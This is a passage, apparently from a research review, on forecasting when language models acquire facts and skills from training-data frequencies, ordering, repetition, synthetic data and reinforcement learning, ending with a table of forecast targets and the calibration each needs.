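Developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so even a skill's frequency in that data is often unavailable. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a study of how models detect metaphors, had to use a general list of word frequencies instead. It found no correlation between a verb's frequency and performance on verbs left out of fine-tuning, but the list may not match the model's training data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that forecast numerical series. A model trained largely on Wikipedia page views did unusually well on new Wikipedia page views, but developers would have to disclose more about their data to settle whether the overlap was the cause.

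Using counts from another corpus can introduce large errors. In Nik Khah's sample, a mid-book sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-2's main corpus and about 10 times in Pythia's, while one from the *Sherlock Holmes* stories appeared 5 and 14 times, respectively. Across all the sentences, the ratio between the two counts was about 27 times larger at the ninetieth percentile than at the tenth. Predicted learning times based on the wrong corpus could be off by similar factors. Researchers can partly infer frequencies from a model's internal representations, but only after the model is trained.

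A forecast based on totals assumes that examples appear at an even rate, which is not true if the data mixture changes during training. Suppose that a run of 2 trillion tokens contains 10,000 statements of a fact, an average of 5 per billion tokens. If the model needs to see the fact 100 times to learn it, the forecast is that it will do so after 20 billion tokens. But if all the statements are in a collection that the developer adds for the last tenth of training, the model will learn the fact after about 1.802 trillion tokens. A forecaster therefore needs to know the order of the data as well as the totals.

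*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that the usual scaling formula fits poorly when models train on the same text repeatedly. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that a shortage of unique text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In the experiments, the increase was greater for larger models. A formula inspired by the quantization model fitted better, but it has five parameters that have to be estimated from training runs.

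A developer can quickly make a rare fact common in the training data by generating thousands of passages about it. Counts from the web are then irrelevant, but at least the developer can count the generated text. Results on TinyStories show that the loss curve can still be forecast when the text is synthetic.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is harder to forecast from data statistics. The model learns from its own attempts, according to how much reward they earn, so there is no fixed corpus to count. How often it practises a skill depends on how often it already uses that skill, which changes during training. *AALC* trains models to give accurate but shorter answers, and the four behaviours it tracks, including backtracking and verification, all became less frequent as training went on.

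Data statistics also can't explain why two models trained on the same data differ, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed alone can greatly change when a skill appears. Signals from inside the run may help. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when abrupt abilities will appear in individual runs of small models by watching for an earlier internal change. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu and colleagues) suggests using the stable order of skills across models to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. Both methods work only once a run is under way.

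How much a forecaster has to learn from trained models depends on the target:

| Forecast target | Evidence | Calibration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order among similar facts | Good when frequencies differ by a factor of ten or more, from planted facts; weak when they are close | None, if the facts are equally hard and appear in similar forms and at similar times |
| Date of one fact | Planted facts give thresholds from about 10 to 1,000 exposures | Threshold from a similar model and text, and a forgetting rate for long runs |
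| Loss curve | Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slope on two small datasets; Liu and Gore dispute it for later training | γ, so far from trained models, and the height and floor of the curve |
| Date of an abstract skill | Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for induction heads | A constant and two exponents from earlier runs for this skill; a usable frequency estimate and a measure of difficulty for most others |
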